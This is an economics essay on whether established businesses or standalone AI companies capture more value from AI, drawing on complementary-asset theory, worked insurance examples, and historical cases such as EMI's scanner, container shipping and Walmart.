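# Whether AI creates more commercial value inside established businesses than in standalone AI companies

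## The claim and how value is counted

Companies now rent artificial intelligence (AI) much as they rent office software, paying a subscription or a fee for each use. Their staff and their own programs can then use a large AI model to draft text, write code, answer customers or read documents. Two kinds of company hope to make money from this. A standalone AI company sells only AI products. Some are model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large models and sell access to them. Others are application companies, which sell a product for one job and usually rent the underlying model from a developer. An established firm had a business before it used AI and mainly sells something else, such as insurance or furniture.

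Many economists, investors and executives argue that established firms will end up with more of the money from AI than standalone AI companies, and that the firms that build AI into their operations faster than their rivals will do best. Stock and venture investors have not always priced companies that way. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's shares sold at a reported valuation of $500 billion. The investment firm EQT wrote in *Why AI Value Won’t Just Accrue to Foundational Models* that such prices suggested the market expected model developers and startups to collect much of the value, but that the market might be wrong.

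Part of the case rests on AI being what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. McKinsey Quarterly's *Where AI will create value* recounts that many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the plant as it was. The large gains came later, when small motors let managers arrange machines around the flow of work. Those gains arose in the factories, while power companies earned what they could charge for electricity.

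### Three comparisons inside the claim

The claim conflates three comparisons: users of AI with sellers of AI, old firms with new ones, and fast adopters with slow ones in the same industry. The new firms include AI-native firms, young companies that designed their product and organisation around AI from the start.

Any of these can support the claim while the others contradict it. Suppose AI becomes so cheap that model developers earn almost nothing, and newly founded insurers use it to take customers from the old ones. Users of AI then gain more than sellers, but old firms lose to new ones. Or suppose Microsoft and Google earn most of the profit by selling AI to everyone else. Old firms then gain more than new ones, but as sellers of AI. Speed of adoption is a separate matter, because an insurer that adopts AI early may win customers from one that adopts it late without changing the insurance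 industry's total profits.

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor writing in the business publication Colossus, uses the shipping container as his model for AI. Malcom McLean's company launched the first container ship in 1956. The advantages were obvious, so every large shipping line entered the business in the 1960s, capacity outran demand, and a rate war wiped out the profits. Neumann finds hardly anyone besides McLean and one of his backers who got rich from containers themselves. The money went to companies that used them to ship goods cheaply, such as IKEA and Walmart. Users therefore gained more than sellers, but old users did not reliably do better than new ones. Sears and Woolworth, both far older than Walmart, went into decline. Using the new technology was not enough either. North Carolina's furniture makers responded to IKEA by importing cheap pieces from China, and their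 Chinese suppliers eventually replaced them.

One historical parallel cannot settle what will happen with AI, and Neumann's depends on his view that AI is the last stage of the computer revolution, not the start of a new one. But his parallel does show that "users win" does not imply "established users win".

### Value created, value captured, revenue, profit, market value

Value created is the total benefit from using AI. The AI seller, the firm that uses the AI, and that firm's workers and customers share this benefit. Value captured is the part that one of them keeps, which for a company is its profit.

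In *Value-Based Business Strategy*, Brandenburger and Stuart define the value created by a chain of supplier, firm and buyer as the most the buyer would pay for the product minus the least the supplier would accept for the inputs. A firm's "added value" is the total value everyone in the market can create together minus the total the others could create without that firm. Under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than its added value. If a rival could immediately supply an equally good product at the same cost, the firm's added value is zero, so under those conditions it cannot expect to keep any of the value created, however useful its product.

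Bowman and Ambrosini's *Value Creation Versus Value Capture* makes a related distinction between use value, which is what customers judge a thing to be worth to them, and exchange value, which exists only at the moment of sale. When a customer pays $30 for something they would have paid $100 for, they gain $70 of value that no company records as revenue.

Revenue, profit and market value often serve as proxies for value captured. Revenue is what customers pay a company, and profit is what remains after its costs. A fast-growing AI seller can have high revenue and no profit. Anthropic's operating losses in 2025, for example, exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Market value is what investors would pay for the whole company, so it depends on the profits they expect in future. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates the revenue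 OpenAI would need to justify the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. If investors want a return of 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow, OpenAI needs about $1.32 trillion of annual revenue in the tenth year. If they want 10% and 40% of revenue becomes free cash flow, it needs $347 billion. In the first case, roughly three quarters of the company's calculated value comes from the years after the tenth. Comparing an AI company's market value with an established firm's extra profit from AI therefore means comparing expected future profits with profits already made.

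### An insurer buys AI

Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI system that handles claims, and the system cuts the insurer's other costs by $5 million. Rival insurers are cutting prices, so the insurer lowers its premiums by $3 million in total and sells the same number of policies as before. The system's seller spends $600,000 on the computing and staff behind the service.

| Party | What it keeps | Where the gain appears |
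|---|---|---|
| AI seller | $1 million of revenue, $0.4 million of profit | The seller's accounts; totals of AI industry revenue |
| Insurer | $5m − $1m − $3m = $1 million of profit | The insurer's accounts; surveys that ask firms about AI and profit |
| Customers | $3 million in lower premiums | Consumer price statistics, and no company's accounts |

The value created is the $5 million saving minus the $0.6 million cost of providing the service, or $4.4 million. The three shares add up to this total, and customers receive more than two thirds of it.

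A researcher who added up the revenue of AI companies would find $1 million and might conclude that AI is a small business. One who asked the insurer whether AI had raised its profit would learn that it had, by $1 million. One who ranked insurers by sales growth would see this insurer's revenue fall by $3 million and might count it among the losers. The largest gain, from lower insurance prices, would appear in the price index for insurance, if anywhere.

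If the $5 million is the pay of claims clerks whom the insurer no longer employs, they lose what the insurer saves. Society gains the full amount only if the clerks find work worth as much elsewhere. If some of them stay unemployed, the value created is less than the saving in the insurer's accounts.

The split also depends on who has competitors. If no other insurer had been able to use such a system, the firm could have left its prices alone and kept $4 million. If every rival had bought the same system, competition would have pushed the price cut towards $4 million and the insurer's gain towards nothing. If there had been only one possible seller, it could have raised its fee towards $5 million. McKinsey Quarterly expects an outcome close to the one where every rival buys, with productivity gains mostly reaching customers and early movers widening their margins only until the rest catch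 up. How long that takes makes a large difference to market value. At a 10% return, an extra $1 million a year is worth $10 million today if it lasts for ever, but about $1.7 million if it lasts two years.

Whether the users gained more than the seller depends on whom one counts. The insurer and its customers together gained $4 million, while the seller made $0.4 million in profit. The insurer's profit alone was also higher than the seller's, but it only just matched the seller's revenue. Since the claim is about commercial value, the fair comparison is between the two companies' profits, with the customers' gain counted separately.

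### The layers of the AI business

The seller in this example is really a chain of sellers. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, divide the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, counts energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications; Jensen Huang is chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. For the question of who profits, four layers are enough:

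- Chips and cloud. Nvidia and others design the processors, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out data centres full of them.
- Models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others train general models and charge for access.
- Applications. Companies turn a model into a product for lawyers, programmers or hospitals.
- The firms that use AI, like the insurer. Neither list gives these firms a layer of their own.

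Money flows down this chain. If the insurer buys from an application company, part of its $1 million goes to a model developer, which passes part of that to a cloud company, which has already paid a chipmaker for its chips. Each layer keeps more when the layer above it can't easily switch suppliers. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips at over 90%, with gross margins (the part of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product) above 70%. Three companies held nearly three quarters of the cloud computing market. The paper counts more than 300 models, but only a handful of firms made the leading ones. These figures date from 2024 and 2025.

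A gain at one stage of the AI supply chain does not necessarily reach companies at later stages. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses a mathematical model of one developer, the firms that adapt its AI model for their own products, and consumers. When computing gets cheaper, the developer's profit and the consumers' benefit always rise. Value created also rises throughout, but the firms in the middle lose profit until computing costs fall below a certain threshold, after which they gain. This result covers one stylised market, but it shows that cheaper AI does not necessarily benefit every business that uses it.

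### Companies on both sides of the line

The biggest companies are hard to classify as either established firms or AI companies. Nvidia first made its chips for video games. Microsoft sold software, and Google sold search advertising, long before either sold access to a large AI model. Frost and colleagues find Nvidia, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft active across most or all of the five layers, often selling a capability to others while also building it for their own use. Large listed American AI companies worked in about two layers each in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Younger companies can also have several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI as a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot.

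Published accounts do not clearly separate AI revenue from other revenue, or the results of established businesses from those of standalone AI companies. Microsoft had revenue of $92.3 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that $33.2 billion of it came from the Azure cloud business, a figure the company had never disclosed before. But customers rent Azure for ordinary websites and databases as well as for AI. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results place most sales under the heading "Agents and Infra", which combines AI products with much older ones. Microsoft's profit also reflects the results of a standalone AI company, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. That investment reduced Microsoft's net income by about $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and increased it by about $0.2 billion in 2026.

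Counting Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as established firms makes the claim nearly true by definition, because they are enormous and very profitable, while counting them as AI companies makes it nearly false. Here, income from selling AI, or the chips and cloud services behind it, counts as sellers' income whichever company earns it, and gains from a company's own use of AI count as users' gains. Where the accounts don't allow that split, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia form a separate group of old firms that supply AI, and their totals go to neither established firms nor standalone AI companies. In the comparison of old firms with new ones, they count as old.

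### Who argues for the claim and who against

Estes, in *Previous Tech Revolutions Rewarded the Builders*, an opinion piece in the magazine Entrepreneur, argues that AI tools are becoming commodities because a competitor can use AI to take an application apart and rebuild it within hours. Estes expects the makers to keep little and the companies that use the tools to gain most. EQT adds that some established firms own customers and data that a newcomer cannot get, and that in industries with little competition they can keep their savings as profit. Huang also places the creation of economic value in the application layer, at the top of the stack. At Davos in January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, he named health care, manufacturing and finance as industries that would benefit. His application layer includes startups that make legal software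 and self-driving cars, so his view doesn't show whether established firms gain more than new ones, though people often take it as support for the claim. EQT owns established companies and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who hopes to profit from AI, so neither is disinterested.

On the other side, London Business School's *Why most leaders are still getting AI wrong* presents the views of the strategy professor Michael Jacobides and the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill. They think few established firms have the digital systems, the data and the habit of experimenting that AI requires, while AI-native startups grow faster with far less money and staff. They also think the startups are at risk. Thornhill thinks established firms may eventually crush them, or the model developers may make many of them obsolete.

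Estes's reasoning has a gap, because if the tools are so easy to copy, the insurer's rivals can have them too. He imagines a company that hands 90% of its administrative work to AI and multiplies its margins tenfold, but that works only if its competitors do nothing. Neumann starts from much the same premise and concludes that consumers will collect most of the gain. To keep its share of the gain, an established firm needs something a rival cannot rent along with the AI, which economists call a complementary asset. EQT's example is Waystar, a portfolio company that processes American hospitals' insurance claims through long-standing connections to insurers. EQT and London Business School differ mainly over how many established firms own a comparable asset and can use it.

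## Why owning customers, data and licences matters

The economist David Teece set out the theory of complementary assets in 1986 to explain why a company that invents a product often earns less from it than the companies that copy it. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, begins with EMI, a British records and electronics company. EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield did the research behind the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional pictures of the body. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years, and left the business in the eighth year.

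Hospitals needed far more training, support and servicing for the scanner than for their usual equipment. EMI could not provide these and was slow to realise that it needed to. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. The law gave EMI little protection, and a competitor could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. That year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another British company. GE later bought what was left of the scanner business. Besides lacking the assets it needed, EMI was hurt by a 1977 federal rule that made hospitals seek approval for expensive machines and shrank the whole market.

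### Teece's argument

Teece first asks how easily others can copy an innovation, which depends on the technology and on the law. Coca-Cola can sell its drink and keep the formula secret, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, is published, so nobody can keep it secret. Patents protect innovations less than people suppose, because competitors can often design around them. Teece concludes that most innovations are easy to copy.

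The stage of the industry also matters. At first, companies compete over what the product should look like, and few build specialised factories or sales networks for a design that may fail. Once one design wins, they compete on price and volume, and having the factories, distribution and service staff starts to matter.

Teece sorts these complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the innovation. A generic asset, such as a factory that makes running shoes, serves many purposes, so anyone can hire it. With a specialised asset, the dependence is one-way. Container shipping depended more on trucks than trucks did on it, because owners could cheaply convert their trucks to carry other loads. With a co-specialised asset, the dependence is mutual. Container ships needed ports with the right equipment, and that equipment was of little use without container ships.

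Who keeps the profit then depends on two things together:

| | Anyone can hire the assets | A few firms control the assets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | The innovator keeps most of the profit | The innovator has time to build or buy the assets, or shares the profit with their owners |
| Easy to copy | Competition passes most of the gain to customers | The owners of the assets keep most of the profit, as GE did |

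Teece adds that established firms could conceivably take all of the profit if they had a complete monopoly over the assets and the innovation was easy to copy. An AI model that every firm can rent on similar terms belongs in the bottom row for the firms that use it.

### Three insurers and one model

Suppose two established insurers, Alder and Birch, and a startup, Cedar, rent the same model to handle claims from small businesses. Before AI, Alder and Birch each spend $100 a year on running a policy, apart from the claims they pay, and competition keeps the charge for this work at $100. The model cuts the cost to $90 for all three. But Cedar has no customers, licence or agents, and acquiring them adds $25 a policy in its early years. Its total cost is $115, so it cannot undercut the established insurers. Alder and Birch can still undercut each other, so the charge falls to $90 and neither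 earns more than before.

Now suppose that Alder's customers would pay an extra $6 a year to avoid the trouble of switching. Alder could charge $106 before AI and can charge $96 afterwards, making a profit of $6 a policy in both cases. The customer relationship protects the profit Alder already had, which is useful if AI brings in new competitors, but it doesn't increase that profit.

Suppose instead that Alder's customers are no more loyal than Birch's, but that Alder has kept thirty years of detailed claims files. Using these files, the model settles claims for $6 a policy less than it can at Birch. Alder's cost per policy is then $84, compared with $90 at Birch, so Alder can charge just under $90 and earn nearly $6 from its files that it would not have earned without AI.

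Only the files make Alder richer because of AI. An asset that every old insurer owns protects those insurers from startups but not from one another. Many people who argue for established firms overlook this and count anything a startup lacks as a way to profit from AI.

### What a startup could buy or build

Cedar's prospects vary by asset. The times below are rough estimates for an insurer of small businesses and would differ in other industries.

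Cedar can acquire customer relationships quickly only by buying another insurer or the right to renew its policies. Otherwise it must win customers one at a time. Policies usually run for a year, so Cedar can compete for each customer annually, but building a large customer base still takes many years. Customer relationships can also outlast the technology they began with. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the synthetic insulin market more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, because of their brands and distribution.

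The value of proprietary data is harder to judge. Cedar can buy general data on businesses and accidents immediately, but its own claims records grow only as its customers have accidents, and an injury lawsuit may take years to settle. The advantage of owning data disappears if good public data exists. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database, and an academic group soon produced a comparable model, RoseTTAFold. A general model that already reads claims forms well also needs fewer old forms to learn from.

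Licences keep fewer startups out of insurance than one might expect. Cedar can sell policies under another insurer's licence in return for a share of the premiums, and can probably arrange this within months. It can also buy a small licensed company, or apply for its own licence and set aside the required capital. Getting a new drug approved is harder. Around 2000, bringing one from the laboratory to approval could cost more than $500 million and take up to 15 years, and about 90% of the compounds that entered clinical trials failed.

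In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) describe "accountability assets", which let a responsible party check and defend an AI system's output. They think these assets matter most when checking the output is expensive and when one company cannot pass the responsibility to another by contract. Cedar can buy liability insurance and hire qualified staff within months, but it cannot buy a long record of decisions that stood up in court, or the reserves that reassure a customer with a large claim.

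How easily Cedar can reach customers depends on who sells Alder's policies. Independent agents sell the policies of many insurers and may add Cedar's as soon as it offers them a good commission. If Alder sells through its own staff, or through a bank that has promised to sell only Alder's policies, Cedar must build a sales force from nothing, which takes years. Many personal computer makers had the same problem in the mid-1980s, when they could not get space on shop shelves.

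Alder's software may also have links to its customers' payroll systems, to repair shops and to banks. Cedar can buy or write the standard connections in weeks or months. Getting the organisations at the other end to agree takes longer, as with Waystar's connections to American health insurers. Persuading a customer to move the records that everyone treats as official takes longer still.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) distinguishes generative AI, which is often easy to adopt, from perceptual AI, which interprets signals from the physical world and needs equipment and engineers. A firm that bases a new way of working on perceptual AI needs physical, local assets that are slow to copy. Established mining companies should therefore be safer from startups than established insurers are.

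### Four industries after a new technology

Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, tested Teece's theory on publicly traded companies in four industries from 1972 to 1997. In each industry, a new technology had made the established firms' technical skills obsolete. The researchers judged whether a company needed generic or specialised assets to sell the new technology, counting co-specialised assets as specialised. They then looked for a lasting change in the established firms' return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money) and return on assets (profit relative to everything the company owns), allowing for economic growth, seasonal effects and industry concentration.

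| Industry | New technology | Assets needed | Trend in old firms' returns | Alliances per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | Down from 1983 | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | Down from 1981 | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialised | Up from 1985 or 1986 | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Mobile telephony | Specialised | Up from 1985 or 1988 | 53 |

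Where the table gives two years, return on equity and return on assets changed direction at different times. In telecommunications, the rise was clear for return on equity but only marginal for return on assets.

The small mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces could sell through independent steel dealers, so they did not need the established steelmakers. Their share of American steel went from nothing to half in thirty years. Biotechnology startups, by contrast, needed someone to take their drugs through clinical trials and sell them to doctors. Genentech developed the first genetically engineered insulin, and Eli Lilly brought it to market in 1982. By the end of the 1990s, established drug companies marketed seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs. They had developed none of the seven but kept about half of the revenue.

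Rothaermel and Hill also compared firms within each industry. Where the assets were specialised, old firms that spent more on research did better after the break. A sales force was apparently worth more to a drug company that understood the new science. Where the assets were generic, plenty of cash helped more, perhaps because the old firm had to buy a newcomer outright. The cash result held for only one of the two profit measures.

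Four cases, two of each kind, are weak evidence. The researchers also classified the assets themselves, long after the industries' outcomes were known. The break-up of the American telephone monopoly in 1984 coincided with the change in telecommunications, and drug companies were also making money from better conventional drugs. Mobile telephony and biotechnology might therefore explain only part of what happened in those industries.

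The personal computer shows how hard it is to classify assets in advance. Teece credited the IBM PC's success to complementary assets. Its technology was ordinary, but IBM's name attracted software writers and secured space in shops, and by mid-1983 at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it. Rothaermel and Hill classified the PC's complementary assets as generic, because newcomers could buy standard parts and reach customers through shops and dealers. They list IBM among the established firms that lost ground to Compaq, Intel and Microsoft. Teece had noticed the cheaper copies of the IBM PC, but still judged that IBM must have earned an attractive return. Anyone who now classifies an insurer's assets as generic or specialised could make a similar mistake.

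### The same theory applied to model developers

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply Teece's theory to predict who will control the market for AI models. They use "incumbents" to mean the large technology companies and leading model developers, so neither Alder nor Birch would count as one.

They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out for long. In March 2023, a week after Meta began to accept requests for access to its Llama model, someone put the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) online. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups descended from Llama. The lasting barriers, in their view, are complementary assets:

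- the computing power to train models
- the capacity to run them for many users
- expertise in safety and governance
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- training data that is not public
- feedback from a large number of users

Meta's plan for 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024 would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few companies to dominate AI models and limit newcomers to building applications on top of them, much as Apple and Google do with smartphone apps.

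This prediction is about the sellers of AI, though people sometimes cite it as support for established firms in general. Alder rents its model just as Cedar does, so a handful of dominant developers would give Alder no advantage over Cedar. Those developers could charge both companies more, which would move value from users to sellers. Azoulay and colleagues are more hopeful about competition among applications, but they worry that concentration among model developers would discourage innovation in the industries that use AI.

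The economist Joshua Gans accepts Azoulay and colleagues' reasoning but doubts that they have identified the decisive assets. In the 1990s, he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. The main winner was Google, which did not exist when that debate began and which solved the problem of finding things online. Gans does not claim to know what the equivalent problem is for AI. Azoulay and colleagues also allow that other assets might prove decisive, and add that the market might then still be concentrated, but among new companies.

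The model market has become less concentrated so far. Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal sellers score 2,000. The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The model market is still over that threshold, so the prediction may yet come true.

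### Are the models interchangeable?

Alder's claims files decide the outcome only if the model itself gives nobody an edge. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies use models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, and through Microsoft's cloud. It finds that models whose weights are public cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Closed models would struggle to sell if buyers saw the two as equivalent. The paper also finds that no single model leads in every use and that most firms do most of their work with one model. Frank Nagle, who studies open-source software, told MIT Sloan that companies avoid the cheaper models partly because of misconceptions and partly because switching can be expensive.

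Prices suggest that some models are much easier to replace than others. In Du's data, the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, while the price of the leading models shows no steady fall. Models that reason at length before they answer cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. Alder can probably choose among many cheap models to sort claims by type, so its advantage in that task would come from what it owns. If only the best model can analyse a dispute, its developer can charge much more.

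If one developer got far ahead and stayed there, its model would move to the top row of Teece's table. The developer could then raise its prices, or use its lead to buy the assets it lacks. This outcome would most damage the argument for established firms, and it could happen even while prices for ordinary models fall.

### Assets that AI makes cheap

AI can also lower the value of what an established firm already owns, most clearly its software. If Alder's advantage is a claims program that took ten years to write, Cedar may now be able to build an adequate one quickly. General models can also sort documents, pull out data and write a first summary, so an insurer gains less from having trained hundreds of people to do this routine work. Teece warned that old firms' boundaries may be fragile when a new technology changes which assets an industry needs.

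Alder's licence, reserves and record of paying claims don't become cheaper to copy in this way. Its links to other systems fall somewhere in between, because an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks, can write the connection but can't make a bank accept it. Of the six kinds of asset, then, AI weakens those that consist mainly of software or ordinary know-how, but not those that depend on law, money or someone else's consent.

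An established firm can also damage its own assets. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for what happens when staff put business rules into instructions for AI agents and nobody records, tests or updates them. If a claims manager tells an agent which claims to pass to a human, that instruction is company policy, even if no one else knows about it. Alder is still responsible for every decision, but it can no longer easily show why it made each one.

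### Application companies with assets of their own

A standalone AI company can also try to acquire complementary assets. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) considers application companies that sell AI products to customers such as accountants, lawyers and hospitals. General-purpose agents can now do much of the work that tied each product together. Some founders and investors therefore advise application companies to "go headless", meaning to give up their own user interfaces and become a service that other companies' agents call on.

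Hydari and Muzaffar think this suits a company whose output is easy to check, such as data taken from invoices. It is dangerous for one whose customers pay for a result that somebody will take responsibility for. The company that runs the agent could build its own version of the service, send the work to a competitor, or learn from what users accept and reject. Contracts with large customers often forbid it to train models on their data, but it still sees which services people use and where those services fail.

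They advise keeping four co-specialised assets: professional signoff, regulated procedures, evidence trails and trusted systems of record. An application company that held all four would have a position like Alder's in insurance, and the profit could then go to a standalone AI company rather than an established business.

An application company can build up evidence trails and official records over years of use. Signoff is harder to acquire because a qualified person or a responsible firm must give it. Hydari and Muzaffar's example in industrial maintenance is C3 AI, whose software monitors equipment for Shell and Dow. The established firm that operates the equipment remains accountable, while its AI supplier provides the evidence and recommendations and may hold the records the firm needs to defend itself. The two depend on each other, and the theory does not predict how they will split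 the gain. Hydari and Muzaffar support their case with examples and do not measure any company's profits.

Responsibility can also move, as it did when robo-advisers, which manage investments by algorithm, registered as investment advisers and took on the legal duties that human advisers owe their clients. Hydari and Muzaffar expect more such shifts where outputs become standard, people can check them statistically, and regulators and customers accept the change. An application company that follows this path in insurance would hold a licence, carry liability and deal directly with policyholders. It would then compete with Alder and Birch as an AI-native insurer, and selling AI would no longer be its main business.

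## How long an early adopter stays ahead

Alder and Birch, the two established insurers, gained nothing from renting the same AI model, but that example assumed both started on the same day. Usually one firm goes first, and until its rivals catch up, its costs are lower while everyone still charges the old price. If rivals can rent the same tool, a firm can earn extra profit from it only during that period.

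### One year ahead, or three

Suppose five insurers each administer a million small-business policies. This costs $100 a policy each year, including an ordinary return for shareholders, and competition keeps the charge at $100. One insurer, Alder, then uses AI to cut its cost by 10%, to $90. The other four could not cover their costs if they charged less than $100, so Alder can keep charging $100 and make an extra $10 a policy, or $10 million a year.

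Once the others have the same system, one of them offers policies at $97 to win customers, another offers $94, and soon the price is $90. Alder's extra profit is gone, even though its system works as well as before.

Birch, however, never adopts. While only Alder is ahead, this costs Birch nothing. When the other three insurers catch up, Birch must either match their $90 price despite its $100 cost, and lose $10 million a year, or hold its price and lose its customers. The table shows the first five years if Birch matches the price.

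| Over five years | Rivals catch up after one year | Rivals catch up after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's extra profit | $10 million | $30 million |
| Extra profit of the three that follow | None | None |
| Birch's loss | $40 million | $20 million |
| Customers' saving | $200 million | $100 million |

If Alder leads by one year, the AI saves the four adopters $170 million, and Alder keeps 6% of that. If it leads by three years, they save $110 million, and Alder keeps 27%. Over ten years, Alder's share drops to about 3% with the one-year lead and 10% with the three-year lead, because its profit from the lead ends while the savings continue. At a 10% return, the one-year lead is worth about $9 million today and the three-year lead about $25 million.

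Adoption also costs money. If Alder had to spend $12 million reorganising its claims department, a one-year lead would never recover the cost. The three followers might spend less, since they could hire people who had already done such work and rent a better and cheaper model. When the lead is short, adopting later can therefore be better than adopting first. Never adopting is worse than either, so an ordinary firm may have to adopt AI even if it expects no gain in profit.

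In financial markets, an investor's advantage can shrink as competitors adopt stronger AI, because the market price then reflects more of the analysis. In the model in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), more computing power helps an investor only to the extent that it reveals something about an asset that the price and the investor's other information do not. In the worked example, an upgrade is worth 0.0233 units of money to an investor whose competitors have weaker AI, but only 0.0102 once those competitors have stronger AI.

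### What innovators kept in the past

William Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the gain from new technology stays with the firms that introduce it in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He counted only profit above the normal return on investment and risk.

The model begins with an industry in which every firm has cost C₀ and competition sets the price at the same level. An innovator cuts its cost to C₁ and manages to keep a fraction α of the saving. It charges

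P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

The innovator keeps a share α of the saving, and customers get the rest through lower prices. Alder's α was 1 during its lead and 0 afterwards. For a small innovation, the innovator's profit is roughly α times the percentage improvement in productivity times the industry's sales.

Nordhaus expects the fraction to shrink gradually as patents expire and rivals imitate the innovation or overtake it. If it erodes at a rate λ, then after θ years the innovator keeps

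α × e^(−λθ)

of the saving. In an industry whose productivity grows at a steady rate h, new innovations replace the fading ones, and the extra profit margin settles at

μ = αh / (λ − h)

In one of Nordhaus's illustrations, α is 0.2, λ is 0.08 and h is 0.018, which gives a margin of 5.8%. If rivals eroded the advantage twice as fast (λ = 0.16), the margin would be 2.5%.

Nordhaus estimated α from official figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, measuring how far income from capital, relative to total costs, rose when productivity grew faster. Eight versions of the calculation put the innovators' first-year share of the gain between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he settled on about 7%. He could not also estimate the rate of erosion from these data, so he assumed 20% a year, which is consistent with how long firms keep renewing their patents. At that rate, half of the initial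 share disappears in three and a half years. An innovator that keeps 7% of the saving at first keeps 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten, while customers go on benefiting. Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of present and future gains combined, and his other versions ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

Nordhaus's estimate of the share of gains that innovators keep is more reliable as a rough magnitude than as an exact figure. Profits and productivity both rise in a boom, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other, and when he tried to estimate year-by-year changes he got negative rates of erosion, which are impossible. American firms also use foreign inventions and earn money from their own inventions abroad, which complicates the estimate. The share is an average, and in some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, patents protect far more of the gain. Still, even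 if the true share were five times as large, customers would have received almost nine tenths of the benefit.

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the boom in technology shares of the late 1990s. He assumed that computing, software and communications made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and that their productivity growth rose to 15% a year. If the entrepreneurs kept most of the gain, their companies would be worth about $5.8 trillion more, close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, the increase would be $410 billion.

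The same warning applies to AI companies today and to the established firms that use AI, because Nordhaus's innovators include any firm that finds a cheaper way to produce something. An insurer with a better way of settling claims is an innovator, as is a model developer, and competitors copy both. The 2.2% doesn't measure how sellers and users of AI divide what they keep. The seller has one advantage, which is that it can collect a small part of the savings of every industry at once, while Alder can collect only on its own policies.

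### Walmart and its imitators

American output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000, up from 1.4% a year from 1972 to 1995. Companies had nearly doubled the pace of their investment in information technology, and many observers credited computers. In *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), the McKinsey Global Institute looked at 59 sectors separately. By its measure, six sectors (retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing) supplied about 2.0 of the 2.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth in 1995–99. The other 53 had almost no productivity growth as a group, although they accounted for 62% of the acceleration in computer equipment per worker.

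The Institute's detailed study of retailing is mostly about Walmart. Walmart opened in 1962 and built very large stores around its own distribution centres, which kept delivery distances short. It used computers to track warehouse stock from 1969, scanned barcodes from 1980 and exchanged orders electronically with suppliers from 1985. It passed part of its savings to customers as low prices, and the extra sales lowered its costs further.

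| | 1987 | 1995 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's productivity lead over other general stores | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Walmart's share of general-store sales | 9% | 27% | 30% |

Walmart was already far ahead in 1987, and its rivals still had not caught up by 1995. They responded seriously only when it had taken more than a quarter of the market. Sears brought in a new chief executive, sold businesses outside its main trade and cut more than a tenth of its general-merchandise staff. Target's vice-chairman called his company the "world's premier student of Wal-Mart". Smaller chains such as Meijer also improved quickly. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *What's right with the US economy*, Walmart's competitors raised their productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999, while Walmart raised its own by 22%.

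How long a lead lasts depends on how frightened the rivals are, as well as on how hard the methods are to copy. Any retailer could buy barcode scanners, but Kmart, once a much stronger company, was in bankruptcy protection by early 2002. Walmart had just become the world's largest company by sales, as The New York Times' *Lessons in Keeping Business Humming, Courtesy of Wal-Mart U* (2002) noted.

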